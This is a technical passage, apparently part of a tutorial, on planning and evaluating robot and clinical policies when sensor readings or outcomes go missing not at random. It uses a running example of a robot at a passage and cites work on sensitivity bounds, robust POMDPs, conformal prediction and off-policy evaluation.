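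The operator proceeded on 55% of silent visits. With Λ = 2, each collision could count for up to 1.45 visits, which lowers the worst-case value of proceeding from 5.2 to 3.1. The worst-case value reaches 0 at Λ = 3.4. The true Λ is 11, because the operator's odds of proceeding were 11:9 overall but 1:9 when the way was blocked. At Λ = 11, the worst-case value is −16.25, which equals the true value of proceeding.

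### Policies with many steps

One way to handle a long sequence is to multiply the weights from every step. With Λ = 2 and two equally common actions, each weight lies between 0.75 and 1.5, so after ten steps the product lies between 0.06 and 58. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such bounds may be too conservative to be useful. For a policy that runs indefinitely, they instead use the ratio of how often it would visit each recorded state to how often the logged policy did. They find the lowest and highest average rewards across all sets of ratios that fit both the log and the sensitivity model. These bounds are *sharp*, meaning that every value between them is consistent with the log and the assumptions.

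In one simulation, the logged actions looked like coin tosses, but a hidden variable set the probability of each action to 1/4 or 3/4. The bounds contained the policy's true value once the parameter reached 3, the actual strength of the confounding. The method assumes that past actions do not influence the hidden variable. The exact calculation is practical only for small problems.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, treat sequences of fixed length. They work backwards from the last step and take the worst case at each one:

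Q(s, a) = α · (average of Y) + (1 − α) · (average of the lowest 1/(1 + Λ) of Y)

Y is the reward plus the worst-case value of the best next action, and α is the smallest possible weight, π + (1 − π)/Λ. An analyst can estimate both averages with standard regression software.

Their method requires the hidden variable to be "memoryless", meaning that its past and present values are connected only through the recorded state. A patient's passing discomfort may meet this requirement, but poverty usually does not. Under some technical conditions, the requirement is equivalent to the recorded states and actions having the Markov property, which an analyst can check by testing whether earlier states improve predictions. In a simple linear model, Bruns-Smith and Zhou show that guarding against confounding reduces the value by an amount that grows at most in proportion to ln Λ. This reduction grows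 linearly with the number of steps if the system is stable, but may grow exponentially if it is unstable.

Hidden variables are more dangerous when they persist across steps. In an example by Namkoong and colleagues, a hidden coin determines the outcome regardless of the actions taken, with heads meaning success. Suppose the person who produced the log took action 1 on 59% of steps if the coin showed heads and 41% if it showed tails. Among ten-step episodes with action 1 throughout, 97% would have heads. An evaluator would conclude that always taking action 1 succeeds 97% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

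Bruns-Smith and Zhou tested their method on simulated patients with a hidden condition that usually persisted from one step to the next. Always giving a moderate treatment was worth 0. Ordinary learning from the confounded log produced a policy worth −2.34, and the best robust version, which also used the previous state, produced one worth −1.57. The robust method helped even though its assumption was false, but still did much worse than always giving the moderate treatment.

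Namkoong and colleagues get tighter bounds by assuming that hidden information affects only one decision, such as whether to give antibiotics when a patient arrives. In a sepsis simulation, the conclusion that antibiotics were better held at confounding levels up to 5.6 with their method, but only up to 1.75 with a cruder bound. A low tipping point can therefore come from a loose bound rather than a fragile conclusion. Tipping points also depend on the scale. Their parameter compares the odds of an action under two hidden conditions, whereas Λ compares one condition with the average. The operator at the window would score 81 on their scale and 11 on the Λ scale.

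More recent work extends both approaches. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses only the range of possible rewards to compute a lower bound on the value of the best policy, as Manski did for single decisions. Such bounds are wide, and *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) describes bounds without further assumptions as "typically vacuous". *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the marginal sensitivity model to choose policies by their worst-case results.

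### How much the experts may have known

Experts' behaviour can hint at how much a log omits. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses people's actions to infer the rewards they seem to pursue. Suppose doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the log omits blood pressure. Analysts using the standard method may conclude that B is better and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) instead assume that the experts acted almost optimally, and estimate the smallest amount of unrecorded information that would make their actions look almost optimal.

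They write the reward in episode n as

r(x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) · zₙₖₐ

The first term is the same for all episodes. The second adjusts the reward for action a near certain points μₖ in observation space, and κ shrinks with distance from each point. Benac and colleagues first fit the shared reward with every z at zero. They then freeze it and fit the z values for each episode, with a penalty on their size. They measure missing information by the average total size of z per episode.

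They tested this on simulated navigation, a cancer simulator and records of 1,684 intensive care stays by patients with low blood pressure. In the two medical settings, they hid some of the recorded variables to see whether the measure would rise:

| Setting | Actions matched without z | Actions matched with z | Size of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden choice | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
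| Navigation, one hidden fact behind two choices | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two independent hidden choices | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer, one weak variable hidden | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

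The navigation figures cover only the places where the hidden information mattered. The measure roughly doubled with two independent hidden facts instead of one, and it barely changed when the intensive care model received variables that contained little information about treatment.

The match of about 90% in intensive care is weaker evidence than it looks, because each stay has 120 adjustable z values for about 60 decisions and the method fits them to the same actions it is scored on, though the penalty keeps many values small. The method also assumes near-optimal decisions, so it counts doctors' mistakes and disagreements as missing information. The changes within each setting are more convincing than the absolute sizes, which depend on modelling choices.

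Benac and colleagues distinguish information that the expert had but the record lacks from information that nobody had. Their method addresses only the first kind, so it could flag the operator's window but not a silence that left both the robot and its log without a reading. It doesn't supply a value for Λ, but it can show an analyst where in the log to suspect confounding and whether to use methods such as Kallus and Zhou's.

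### Is the range arbitrary?

Any range needs defending, because an analyst could choose one to get the answer they want. This applies to assuming MAR too, which amounts to choosing a range that contains only the value 1. The tipping point does not depend on the range. Two engineers who disagree about the sensor can agree that the decision flips at 5.4, and then look for evidence about whether the true value is above or below that.

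Experts can help set the range. Namkoong and colleagues suggest consulting the doctors who made the decisions. Leacy and colleagues combined expert opinion with a study in Malawi that tracked who refused repeat HIV tests, but they acknowledge that choosing values can be hard. For people who had never been tested, they used odds ratios from 0.75 to 1.33 and later suggested that 0.5 to 2 might be reasonable. Experts who cannot name a range may still be able to judge whether the values beyond the tipping point are plausible.

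The builder could ask several engineers separately how many times, in 100 visits when the passage is blocked, the sensor would give no reading. The log records 30 reported blockages, so each answer determines the odds ratio. If an answer is above 47, the robot should wait. The engineers should answer before they learn this threshold.

Analysts can also benchmark the hidden influence against recorded ones. Bruns-Smith and Zhou remove one recorded variable at a time and measure how much the predicted odds of each treatment change. If smoking is the strongest recorded influence and changes the odds by a factor of 3, an analyst might argue that no unrecorded variable matters more and set Λ to 3. In their study of sepsis records, 90% of the changes were below a factor of 1.42 and 99% were below 2.48. As they raised Λ from 1 to 2.5, the recommended treatments shifted from fluids towards drugs that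 raise blood pressure, so the policy was sensitive to confounding well within the benchmarked range.

Benchmarks also have weaknesses. Removing one variable may change little if the others carry the same information, and the analyst still has to choose between the 90%, 99% and maximum figures. The argument is also more persuasive for hospital records, which staff keep partly to document the reasons for treatment, than for a sensor with unplanned failures. If the passage robot had logged only its battery charge and the time of day, their weak influence on the sensor would have suggested a narrow range, and the builder would have missed the steam.

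## Choose actions under uncertainty about the missing state

Suppose the builder has followed up enough silent visits to trust that the way is blocked on 43.75% of them. The robot still has to use that probability to choose an action, and several common methods discard most of the information in it.

One method is to fill in the missing state with its most likely value. "Clear" has a probability of 56.25%, so the robot proceeds as if the sensor had reported a clear passage, and loses 16.25 on average. The robot's belief was correct, but its planner received only the value "clear" and not the probability.

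Multiple imputation keeps the uncertainty, but the result then depends on how the planner combines the draws. Suppose the robot draws several possible states, works out the best action for each, and picks one of those actions at random. It will proceed in 56% of silences, however many draws it makes. A majority vote would be worse, since with enough draws the robot would nearly always proceed. The better method is to average the payoff of each action over the draws and only then choose:

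| How the robot uses its belief | What it does in a silence | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the most likely value | Proceeds | −16.25 |
| Picks at random among the actions that suit its draws | Proceeds 56% of the time, otherwise waits | −9.14 |
| Averages payoffs, without the second sensor | Waits | 0 |
| Averages payoffs, with the second sensor | Pays 2 and acts on the reading | 3.625 |

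A planner that solves the problem separately for each draw of the missing state will never use the second sensor, because it treats the state as known in each draw. A robot that knew the way was clear would proceed without checking, and one that knew it was blocked would wait. The second sensor is useful only when the robot doesn't know which is true.

Averaging can also go wrong if the values come from records in which the state was always visible. Suppose the robot can pause without penalty. In such records, a pause is worth 10 when the way is clear, because the robot sees that it is clear and proceeds, and 0 when the way is blocked. The average is 5.625, which is more than the second sensor is worth. The robot therefore pauses, learns nothing, and pauses again. Engineers call this averaging shortcut QMDP. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho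 and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the design of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, relies on QMDP, and that such a policy needs checking against a range of sensor models.

### What a second look is worth

If the probability of a blockage is p, proceeding earns 10 − 60p on average and using the second sensor earns 8 − 10p. The two are equal at p = 0.04. The robot that learned only from reports estimates p at 0.036, just below that threshold, so it declines the sensor. By its estimate, proceeding earns 7.86 on average and using the sensor earns 7.64.

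An odds ratio of 1.125 between silence and blockage corresponds to p = 0.04. When the robot could only proceed or wait, the tipping point at which proceeding stopped being the best action was an odds ratio of 5.4. With the second sensor available, the tipping point falls to about 1.1. Using the sensor is then the best choice up to an odds ratio of 108, above which waiting is best. A builder who is unsure whether the true ratio is 3 or 50 no longer needs to find out, because using the sensor is the best choice in both cases.

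The *value of information* is how much more reward an agent can expect if it learns the state before acting than if it doesn't. At the correct belief, a robot can expect 5.625 if it learns the state for free and at most 0 without the reading, so the reading is worth 5.625. The robot trained on reports values the same reading at 9.64 − 7.86 = 1.79, just below the 2 deducted for taking it. A robot that underestimates the danger also underestimates the value of checking, so it skips readings that would reveal its mistake.

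Checking with the second sensor protects against collisions and loses little if silence carries no information. In that case, each use would leave the robot 0.21 worse off than proceeding. The follow-up of 48 silent visits would then lose about 10 in total, a fifth of the loss from one collision.

The robot might also stay where it is and try the first sensor again. The value of trying again depends on why the sensor was silent. Suppose another try is free. If successive silences are independent given the state of the passage, trying once more and then choosing the best action is worth 5.06, which is 1.44 more than going straight to the second sensor. If the cause is steam that lasts for the whole visit, trying again adds only 0.33.

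### Imputation pathways in a grid world

*Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL* (Chasalow, Wu and Murphy, 2025) studies an agent that has to impute, act and learn at every step. The method keeps K parallel *imputation pathways*, each a complete version of the agent's history. When part of a state is missing, the method draws a value for each pathway based on the observed parts, that pathway's previous state and the last action, so an early wrong guess can lead to later ones in the same pathway. When the agent observes a complete state, every pathway uses it, so their current states match again.

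The pathways share one table of Q values. At each step, the agent updates the table once per pathway, with the step size α divided by K. If all the pathways agree, the small updates fall on the same entry. If they disagree, the updates spread over several entries, so an uncertain experience changes each entry less.

K small updates add up to less than one full update, because each starts from where the previous one ended. With ten pathways and α = 0.1, they move the estimate 9.6% of the way to its target instead of 10%. With α = 1, they move it 65% of the way instead of all the way. Chasalow and colleagues tried both step sizes and treat the difference as negligible, but it is negligible only for the smaller one.

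The agent must also learn the transition probabilities it draws from. A *conservative* version counts only transitions with a complete state before and after. A *synthetic* version also counts imputed transitions, each with weight 1/K. The synthetic version uses partly recorded states that the other discards, but it can treat its own guesses as evidence. To act, the agent finds the best action for each pathway's current state and picks one of them at random, the method that proceeds 56% of the time at the passage. The researchers leave averaging the Q values to future work.

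Their test environment is a grid of eight by eight squares. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and earns 100 for reaching a goal on the right. Each step costs 1, and stepping into water costs 10. A bridge over the water gives the shortest route, and a longer way round is safer. The water sometimes floods neighbouring squares, and wind sometimes pushes the agent off course. The state consists of two coordinates and a colour that signals danger: green for safe, red for unsafe, and orange for either, depending on the position. The experiments used three missingness processes:

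- Each coordinate and the colour go missing independently, at the same rate everywhere (MCAR).
- Values go missing more often on orange and red squares. This is MAR if the colour itself always arrives and MNAR if it can be missing too.
- Values go missing more often inside a patch of fog in one corner of the grid (MNAR).

The simpler alternatives were to act at random when anything was missing, reuse the last recorded values, draw a single imputation, or treat "missing" as one more value that a coordinate or colour can take. When values were missing completely at random at a low rate, most methods did about equally well. At higher rates, using ten draws gave better results for reward, steps in the water and route length. Going from one pathway to five helped more than going from five to ten.

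Multiple imputation also did best in all four settings where missingness depended on colour. In the harshest, values went missing 20% of the time on green squares, 40% on orange and 60% on red. This setting is the most like the passage example, because readings go missing more often where there is danger, but its agent had an easier task. The agent could usually infer its rough position from its previous position and whichever values arrived, while the passage robot loses its only reading. The penalty for stepping into the water was also only a tenth of the reward for reaching the goal, while the penalty for a collision in the passage is five times the reward for a clear passage.

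Learning was slightly slower when the colour could also be missing. Chasalow and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether this was because the data were MNAR or because more values were missing. Separating the two would require a comparison with MCAR data that has the same overall share of values missing. Each curve also averages only five trials and shows the best of several settings for that method, so small differences between methods mean little.

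### "Missing" as a state of its own

The exception was when values went missing half the time inside the fog and never outside it. Treating "missing" as a state then matched or beat the synthetic version of multiple imputation, because a missing value meant that the agent was in the fog. The imputing agent had seldom recorded a position there, so it often guessed a position outside, and the synthetic version counted those guesses as real transitions. The conservative version still performed well. When values instead went missing 25% of the time inside the fog and 10% of the time outside, a missing value was weaker evidence of fog, and multiple imputation again did better.

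The passage resembles the first kind of fog. A robot that stores a separate value for each action under "no reading" will learn that proceeding without a reading earns −16.25 on average, waiting earns 0 and using the second sensor earns 3.625. It can learn these values without knowing how often the way is blocked, but it learns from its own collisions, and 44% of its attempts to proceed without a reading will end in one. The values also become wrong if somebody fixes the steam leak.

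Imputation, by contrast, can distort what the robot has learned about visits with reports. Suppose the robot draws one state for each visit without a report, using a model trained on reports. It will draw "clear" 27 times out of 28, and each time it will proceed and record the result as the outcome of proceeding when the way is clear. The 810 real cases average 10 and the 154 imputed ones average −16.25, so the stored value falls to about 5.8. If the robot tries the second sensor equally often on both kinds of visit, the stored value for using it when the way is "clear" will be about 7.3, so the robot would learn to use the second sensor even after the first had reported a clear way.

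Chasalow and colleagues describe the trade-off in a simpler, non-sequential problem. Under MAR, imputation biases the estimated rewards towards the average over all states, while a separate "missing" state avoids the bias but leaves fewer examples for each estimate. When values are missing completely at random, the separate state therefore does worst at moderate rates of missingness. At low rates the agent seldom needs it, and at very high rates nearly everything falls into a few "missing" states that the agent visits often. They suggest giving the agent both the imputed values and a record of what was missing.

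The agent could also stay in place, so that it might learn to wait for a better reading. This option made no consistent difference, and an agent that always took the highest-value action learned not to use it. Q-learning treats an imputed state as a fully observed one, so waiting for a better reading has no apparent benefit.

### Planning for the worst case

A builder who trusts no single estimate can choose the action whose worst result is best. Suppose the odds ratio between silence and blockage could be anything from 1 to 21. Proceeding earns 7.86 on average if the ratio is 1 and −16.25 if it is 21. Waiting always earns 0, and using the second sensor earns between 3.625 and 7.64. The worst-case rule therefore selects the second sensor. If the ratio is 1, this choice earns 0.21 less per silence than proceeding.

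A *robust POMDP* applies the same rule to a sequence of decisions. Each uncertain probability gets a range, called an *uncertainty set*, instead of a single value. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, look for the policy π with the lowest expected cost J under the worst model T in the set 𝒯:

π* = argmin_π max_{T ∈ 𝒯} J(π, T)

The algorithm computes a policy for one model in the set, finds the model in which that policy does worst, trains on that model, and repeats. The policies are finite-state controllers, which have a limited number of memory states, so the algorithm can calculate the worst case exactly. If the true model is in the set, the policy will do at least as well on average as its calculated worst case.

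When data are MNAR, a set based on the sampling error in the log can exclude the true model. With 30 reports of "blocked" among 840, the 95% interval is about 2.5% to 5.1%. Under that interval, a robot that could only proceed or wait would proceed in a silence. Its calculated average reward would be at least 6.9, but its true average would be −16.25. A longer log would narrow the interval around the wrong number. The range has to come from evidence about the silent visits, such as the follow-up that put the odds ratio between 12 and 37.

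The shape of the set matters too. Most robust methods assume *rectangularity*, meaning that the worst case can take a different value for each state and action independently. Galesloot and colleagues also let it change from one step to the next. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) calls a set non-rectangular if this independence is not known to hold. If a sensor has one unknown but fixed failure rate, letting the rate change makes the planner too pessimistic. Suppose a route has two stops, and the robot earns 5 at one and loses 3 at the other, depending on whether silence indicates steam. If the answer is the same at both stops, the route earns 2 either way. A planner that lets the answer change between stops will expect to lose 3 at both, for a total loss of 6. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) avoids this by choosing the worst case from a list of complete models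 and keeping it the same at every step.

Kraske and colleagues calculate a tipping point for a whole policy, which is the largest error in the observation probabilities that a finished policy can tolerate before its value falls by more than a chosen amount. Allowing a larger error can only make the worst case worse, so their algorithm can find the limit by repeatedly halving the search interval. The limit varies widely between problems. In *Tiger*, a standard test problem in which an agent listens at two doors to find out which one hides a tiger, an error of 0.0031 can lower the policy's value by 5%. In *RockSample*, where a rover inspects rocks, the same loss takes an error of 0.1413, and no error in the sensor model could lower the value by more than 35%.

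This check has two limitations when readings are missing. The algorithm ignores observations that the original model gave zero probability, so if that model assumes the sensor never fails, the result doesn't account for silence. The algorithm also varies only the sensor model. At the passage, suppose the original model has a 1/28 chance of a blockage and a 16% chance of silence in both states, and the policy proceeds when the sensor is silent. Its expected reward per visit is 9.36. Raising the chance of silence when the way is blocked to the true 70% lowers this only to 8.39, which looks tolerable. The policy actually earns 5.5, because the base rate is also wrong. Under MNAR, the same missing readings distort both the sensor model and the base rate, so an auditor has to vary both.

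### Limits on the chance of harm

Rewards put collisions and delays on one scale, which some builders are unwilling to do. A *chance constraint* instead sets a limit on the probability of harm and lets the agent pursue reward within it. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives the form

P(Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ

where c is the safety cost of each step, γ discounts later steps, d is the total the agent may incur and δ is the allowed probability of exceeding it.

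The risk limit can apply to a whole mission or to each moment, and *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) warns against confusing the two. A robot that accepts a 5% risk of collision during each of ten independent gaps in observation has about a 40% chance of at least one collision. If the limit applies only to each moment, the chance of avoiding every collision can fall towards zero over a long enough mission.

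A partially informed agent has to calculate the probability from its belief, so the constraint is only as reliable as that belief. With a limit of 5% per silence, the robot trained on reports may proceed because its estimated risk is 3.6%. It will collide in 43.75% of silences while staying within the limit by its own estimate. Over ten silences, it calculates a 30% chance of at least one collision, but the true figure is 99.7%. Tightening the limit to 3% would stop the robot, but only because 3% is below its mistaken estimate.

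### Prediction sets and the cases that set them

*Conformal prediction*, which set the pouring thresholds for the bottles of rice, can also give the planner a set of possible values. The builder takes n cases with known outcomes and scores each one, with a higher score when the model assigned the true outcome a lower probability. For a target of 95%, the threshold is the ⌈0.95(n + 1)⌉-th lowest score. In a new case, the set contains every value whose score is at or below the threshold. It will include the true value at least 95% of the time if the new case is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information.

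At the passage, this fails if the builder calibrates on the 840 visits with a report. The 810 clear ones all have the same low score, and the threshold equals that score, so the set always contains only "clear". That is correct for 96.4% of the calibration visits, 90% of all visits, and 56% of silent ones. The silent visits are not exchangeable with the others, because blockages make silence more likely.

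The guarantee is more robust when only the model's inputs are missing. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) shows that the prediction sets reach their target coverage on average under any missingness process and imputation method, though coverage can be higher for some patterns of missing inputs than for others. But this requires calibration cases with known outcomes for every pattern, and the passage log has no outcomes for the silent visits.

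The random follow-up with the second sensor supplied outcomes for 48 silent visits. Calibrating on these alone gives the set "clear or blocked", and a planner can respond by looking. A builder who knows the silence rates could instead reweight the reports. Weighting each of the 30 "blocked" reports by 0.7/0.3 and each of the 810 "clear" reports by 0.1/0.9 gives 70 and 90, the true numbers for the silent visits. According to *Multiply Robust Conformal Risk Control with Coarsened Data* (2025), weighting gives valid sets when the relevant ratio or recording probability is known. However, the usual weights depend only on recorded variables, and the review *Conformal Prediction* (2024) traces them to an assumption of ignorability. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) describes a method for when that assumption fails. Its sets keep their average coverage as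 long as the hidden influence stays below a stated limit, which the builder has to justify in the same way as a range of odds ratios.

Separate calibration for each pattern of gaps has had mixed results on real records. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested it on predictions of death in intensive care, calibrating separately for patients with and without a certain measurement. Across two databases and three prediction models, this reduced the average error in coverage for the worse-covered group by a median of 1.9 percentage points. The method's guarantee does not extend to new hospitals, where staff may measure different patients. In separate evaluations of each hospital in the larger database, the improvement shrank for two models and became a slight deterioration for the third, although that reversal could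 be chance.

### Robust control in a latent space

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, combine conformal prediction with worst-case planning in a world model that works from images. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the model to predict the next latent state, and measure its errors on transitions that it did not train on.
2. Use conformal prediction to find a bound on the error. For a total failure probability δ over T steps, the bound may fail with probability δ/T at each step.
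3. Around the planned path, compute a tube that contains every latent state the system could reach if each error stays within the bound.
4. Accept a plan only if the whole tube lies in a region that a learned classifier labels safe and that resembles the calibration data.

The system stays inside the tube with probability at least 1 − δ if its errors in operation are exchangeable with those in the calibration set. A 10% failure probability over 20 steps allows a 0.5% failure probability per step, which requires at least 199 calibration transitions for a finite bound. The theorem covers only the latent state. The classifier can still label an unsafe state safe, and it has its own calibrated error rate.

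In one simulated task, two robot arms moved a rope past an obstacle. The method avoided the obstacle in all trials and reached the goal in 88.6%. The same planner without constraints always reached the goal but was safe in only 54.3% of trials. In another task, an arm had to move a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 cm. The full method kept the gripper below this limit in 94.3% of trials, while a version that included the limit but made no allowance for model errors did so in about 30%.

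Nath and colleagues assume that an image arrives at every step, and they collect calibration data with varied starting points and goals so that it resembles operation. A camera that fails near obstacles would undermine this. Suppose 10% of transitions happen near an obstacle and have the largest prediction errors, but they make up only 3.6% of the calibration set because the camera loses many of them. A bound that covers 95% of the recorded errors could then exclude every transition near an obstacle and fail at least 10% of the time in operation, instead of 5%. Requiring the planner to stay near the calibration data gives some protection, because it will avoid regions from which almost no images survived, but this doesn't help where safe and dangerous situations look alike in the latent space.

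### Several futures, and a parked van

A world model can also generate several possible futures. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to find a fridge outside its field of view. A model that predicts a single future tends to put the fridge where it stood in the training data. Their model draws ten futures for each candidate series of actions. The planner scores a series higher if its futures come close to the goal, and adds a bonus, weighted by β, if they differ from one another.

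In simulated kitchens where less than half of the fridge was visible at the start, the robot succeeded in one of six episodes without the bonus and five of six with it. When the fridge was fully visible, the bonus lowered successes from 21 to 19 out of 22. There were few episodes, but the pattern makes sense because the robot doesn't need to explore once it can see its goal.

A bonus for disagreement would be a poor guide at the passage because it rewards any action with an uncertain outcome, including driving into a passage that may be blocked. Using the second sensor resolves the same uncertainty without risking a collision, but a planner can take that advantage into account only if it also considers how bad each outcome is. Bias in the training data also affects the sampled futures. With the model trained on reports, all ten futures will show a clear way in 70% of silences, compared with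 0.3% if the model used the correct probability.

Drivers face a similar problem at parked vehicles, and a driverless car can deal with it without estimating how often anyone is hidden there. Suppose a van blocks the view of the pavement, and the car plans as if a person could step into its lane 10 metres ahead. If it takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s², its speed v has to satisfy

0.5v + v²/12 ≤ 10

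which gives a limit of about 30 km/h. At 50 km/h, it would need 23 metres to stop. The car can also move towards the middle of the road, which lets it see behind the van sooner. This is the equivalent of using the second sensor, and it costs almost nothing.

The plan avoids the MNAR problem because it doesn't use the recorded rate of pedestrians, which may be too low for hidden places. It relies instead on a physical assumption about how close ahead a person could appear, and the speed limit is sensitive to that assumption. If a person could appear one metre ahead, the limit would drop below 6 km/h, about walking pace, past every parked vehicle in the city.

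### The price of caution

Slowing the car to 30 km/h for 20 metres and speeding up again adds about two seconds. If somebody steps out from behind one van in 100,000, the delays add up to about 56 hours for each person who steps out, which most people would accept to prevent a serious injury. Slowing to walking pace would add much more time, and passengers may go back to driving themselves if the car crawls through every street.

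Strict limits can also leave an agent with nothing useful to do. *Terminal Matters* (2026) notes that a planner may find no feasible plan if the required probability of reaching the goal is too high. It therefore includes a lower bound on that probability in the planner's objective, so the planner tries to increase the probability but doesn't have to meet a fixed threshold.

Prediction sets have a similar drawback. One of the death predictors that You and colleagues tested produced sets that contained the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients, close to the 90% target, but the sets included death for only 16.1% of those who died. Calibrating by risk and outcome together raised that share to 90.8%, but the set was then "survives or dies" for 63.7% of patients. Such a set is useful if the doctor can order a cheap further test, though it may do harm if the only response is to treat everyone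 as dying.

The passage robot has the same choice. Over all 1,000 visits, it earns 8.1 per visit if it waits in every silence, 8.68 if it uses the second sensor, and 5.5 if it proceeds. If silence were uninformative, waiting would earn about 1.26 less per visit than proceeding, and using the second sensor only 0.03 less. Also, when the robot waits, its log doesn't record whether the way was blocked, so a needlessly cautious robot gets no evidence that it could wait less often. Even where waiting is the better action, the builder should have the robot use the second sensor on a random sample of silent visits.

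## Evaluate a policy from incomplete logs

Before a robot adopts a new policy, its builder wants to know how much reward the policy would earn. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates this from a log the robot collected under another policy. So far the passage log has been missing only sensor readings, but a log can also be missing rewards.

Suppose the robot's old policy was to proceed on all 160 silent visits and radio back its reward. It reported all 90 clear visits. On the 70 blocked visits it hit the obstacle, and six out of seven collisions broke the radio, so the log contains only 10 collisions. The 100 recorded rewards average (90 × 10 − 10 × 50) / 100 = 4, while the true average is −16.25. Using the second sensor earns 3.625 on average, so a builder who trusts this log will keep the old policy.

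A longer log would only make the builder more confident. If Y is the reward and p is the chance that a reward of that size gets into the log, then

E[Y | recorded] − E[Y] = Cov(Y, p) / E[p]

Here the right-hand side is 20.25 for any number of visits. More visits do narrow the confidence interval, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recorded rewards. The 95% interval around 4 runs from about 0.5 to 7.5 with 100 rewards and from 3.65 to 4.35 with 10,000. With 10,000 rewards, proceeding now therefore seems reliably better than using the second sensor.

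A policy can also look worse than it is. If patients who recover go home before anyone records the result, the log will contain too few good outcomes. Missing data can also hide differences between policies. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film service whose users rate only the films they enjoy. Comedy and horror might then both average five stars, and the service would recommend them equally to everyone.

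### Runs that end early

Wang and colleagues study logs in which each run, or *trajectory*, is complete up to some step and has no records after it. For example, a patient in state Sₜ receives treatment Aₜ but may drop out before anyone logs the reward Rₜ₊₁ and the next state Sₜ₊₁. Dropout is MNAR if it depends on that unseen reward or state even after accounting for the recorded history. Otherwise, it is MAR.

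The simplest method is the *complete-case* estimator, which uses every step whose next state is in the log and ignores the others. It relies on the Bellman equation,

E[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) | Sₜ, Aₜ] = 0

where Q is the long-run reward of an action followed by the policy under evaluation, V is the value of a state under that policy, and γ discounts later rewards. Wang and colleagues prove that the complete-case estimate converges to the true value under MAR but can be biased under MNAR. To see why, take patients with the same recorded state and treatment. Under MAR, those who stay have the same distribution of next states as those who leave, so the equation still holds on average among those who stay. If patients leave because they are about to recover, those who stay have worse next states, and it no longer holds.

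The proof assumes that the logged state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and it covers only single steps. Discarding every run that ended early can introduce bias even under MAR, because runs are more likely to finish if they pass through states where patients seldom drop out. The early steps of the remaining runs therefore lead to those states too often.

### Weighting the steps that remain

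*Inverse probability weighting* corrects the bias by letting each recorded step stand for similar steps that went missing. If λ is the chance of dropping out at a step, the step gets a weight of 1/(1 − λ). The log above contains one collision in seven, so each recorded collision counts seven times:

(90 × 10 − 7 × 10 × 50) / 160 = −16.25

This needs at least some collisions in the log. If every collision broke the radio, no weight could bring them back.

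The difficulty is learning λ, because the next state is missing for everyone who dropped out, so an analyst cannot train an ordinary classifier to predict dropout from it. Wang and colleagues therefore require a shadow variable, which helps predict the missing outcome but has no other link to whether the log contains that outcome.

In an invented example, 200 patients have the same treatment and the same recorded state, except that half had a high score on an earlier test and half a low one. Each patient will next be either well or unwell. Well patients are more likely to leave before the next reading, and the earlier score has no further effect on who leaves:

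| Earlier score | Recorded as well | Recorded as unwell | Left the record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 18 | 42 | 100 |
| Low | 15 | 63 | 22 | 100 |

Among the 136 patients still on record, 40% are well. Let each recorded well patient have weight w and each unwell one weight u. The weighted patients in each row must add up to 100:

40w + 18u = 100

15w + 63u = 100

The solution is w = 2 and u = 1.11, so half of the well patients and a tenth of the unwell ones left. The weighted number of well patients is 2 × 55 = 110, or 55% of the 200. As with repeated visits to the passage, this works only because the two rows differ. If the earlier score affected discharge directly, each row would need its own weights, and there would be four unknowns but only two equations.

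*Identification, Doubly Robust Estimation, and Semiparametric Efficiency Theory of Nonignorable Missing Data With a Shadow Variable* (2015) expresses the departure from MAR as a log odds ratio, as the sensitivity analysis at the passage did. With a suitable shadow variable, the analyst can estimate that number instead of assuming a range for it.

### More data, worse coverage

Wang and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where the state is a pair of numbers, there are two actions, and dropout becomes more likely as the unseen reward rises. One of the two numbers is a valid shadow variable by design. They generated 250 logs of each size, with up to ten steps per trajectory, and counted how many of the 95% intervals contained the policy's true value:

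| Dropout and estimator | Bias, 500 trajectories | Coverage | Bias, 1,000 trajectories | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAR, complete-case | −0.028 | 97.2% | −0.029 | 94.4% |
| MNAR, complete-case | −0.598 | 90.4% | −0.614 | 82.0% |
| MNAR, parametric weighting | −0.016 | 97.6% | −0.023 | 94.0% |
| MNAR, semi-parametric weighting | 0.015 | 96.0% | 0.003 | 93.2% |

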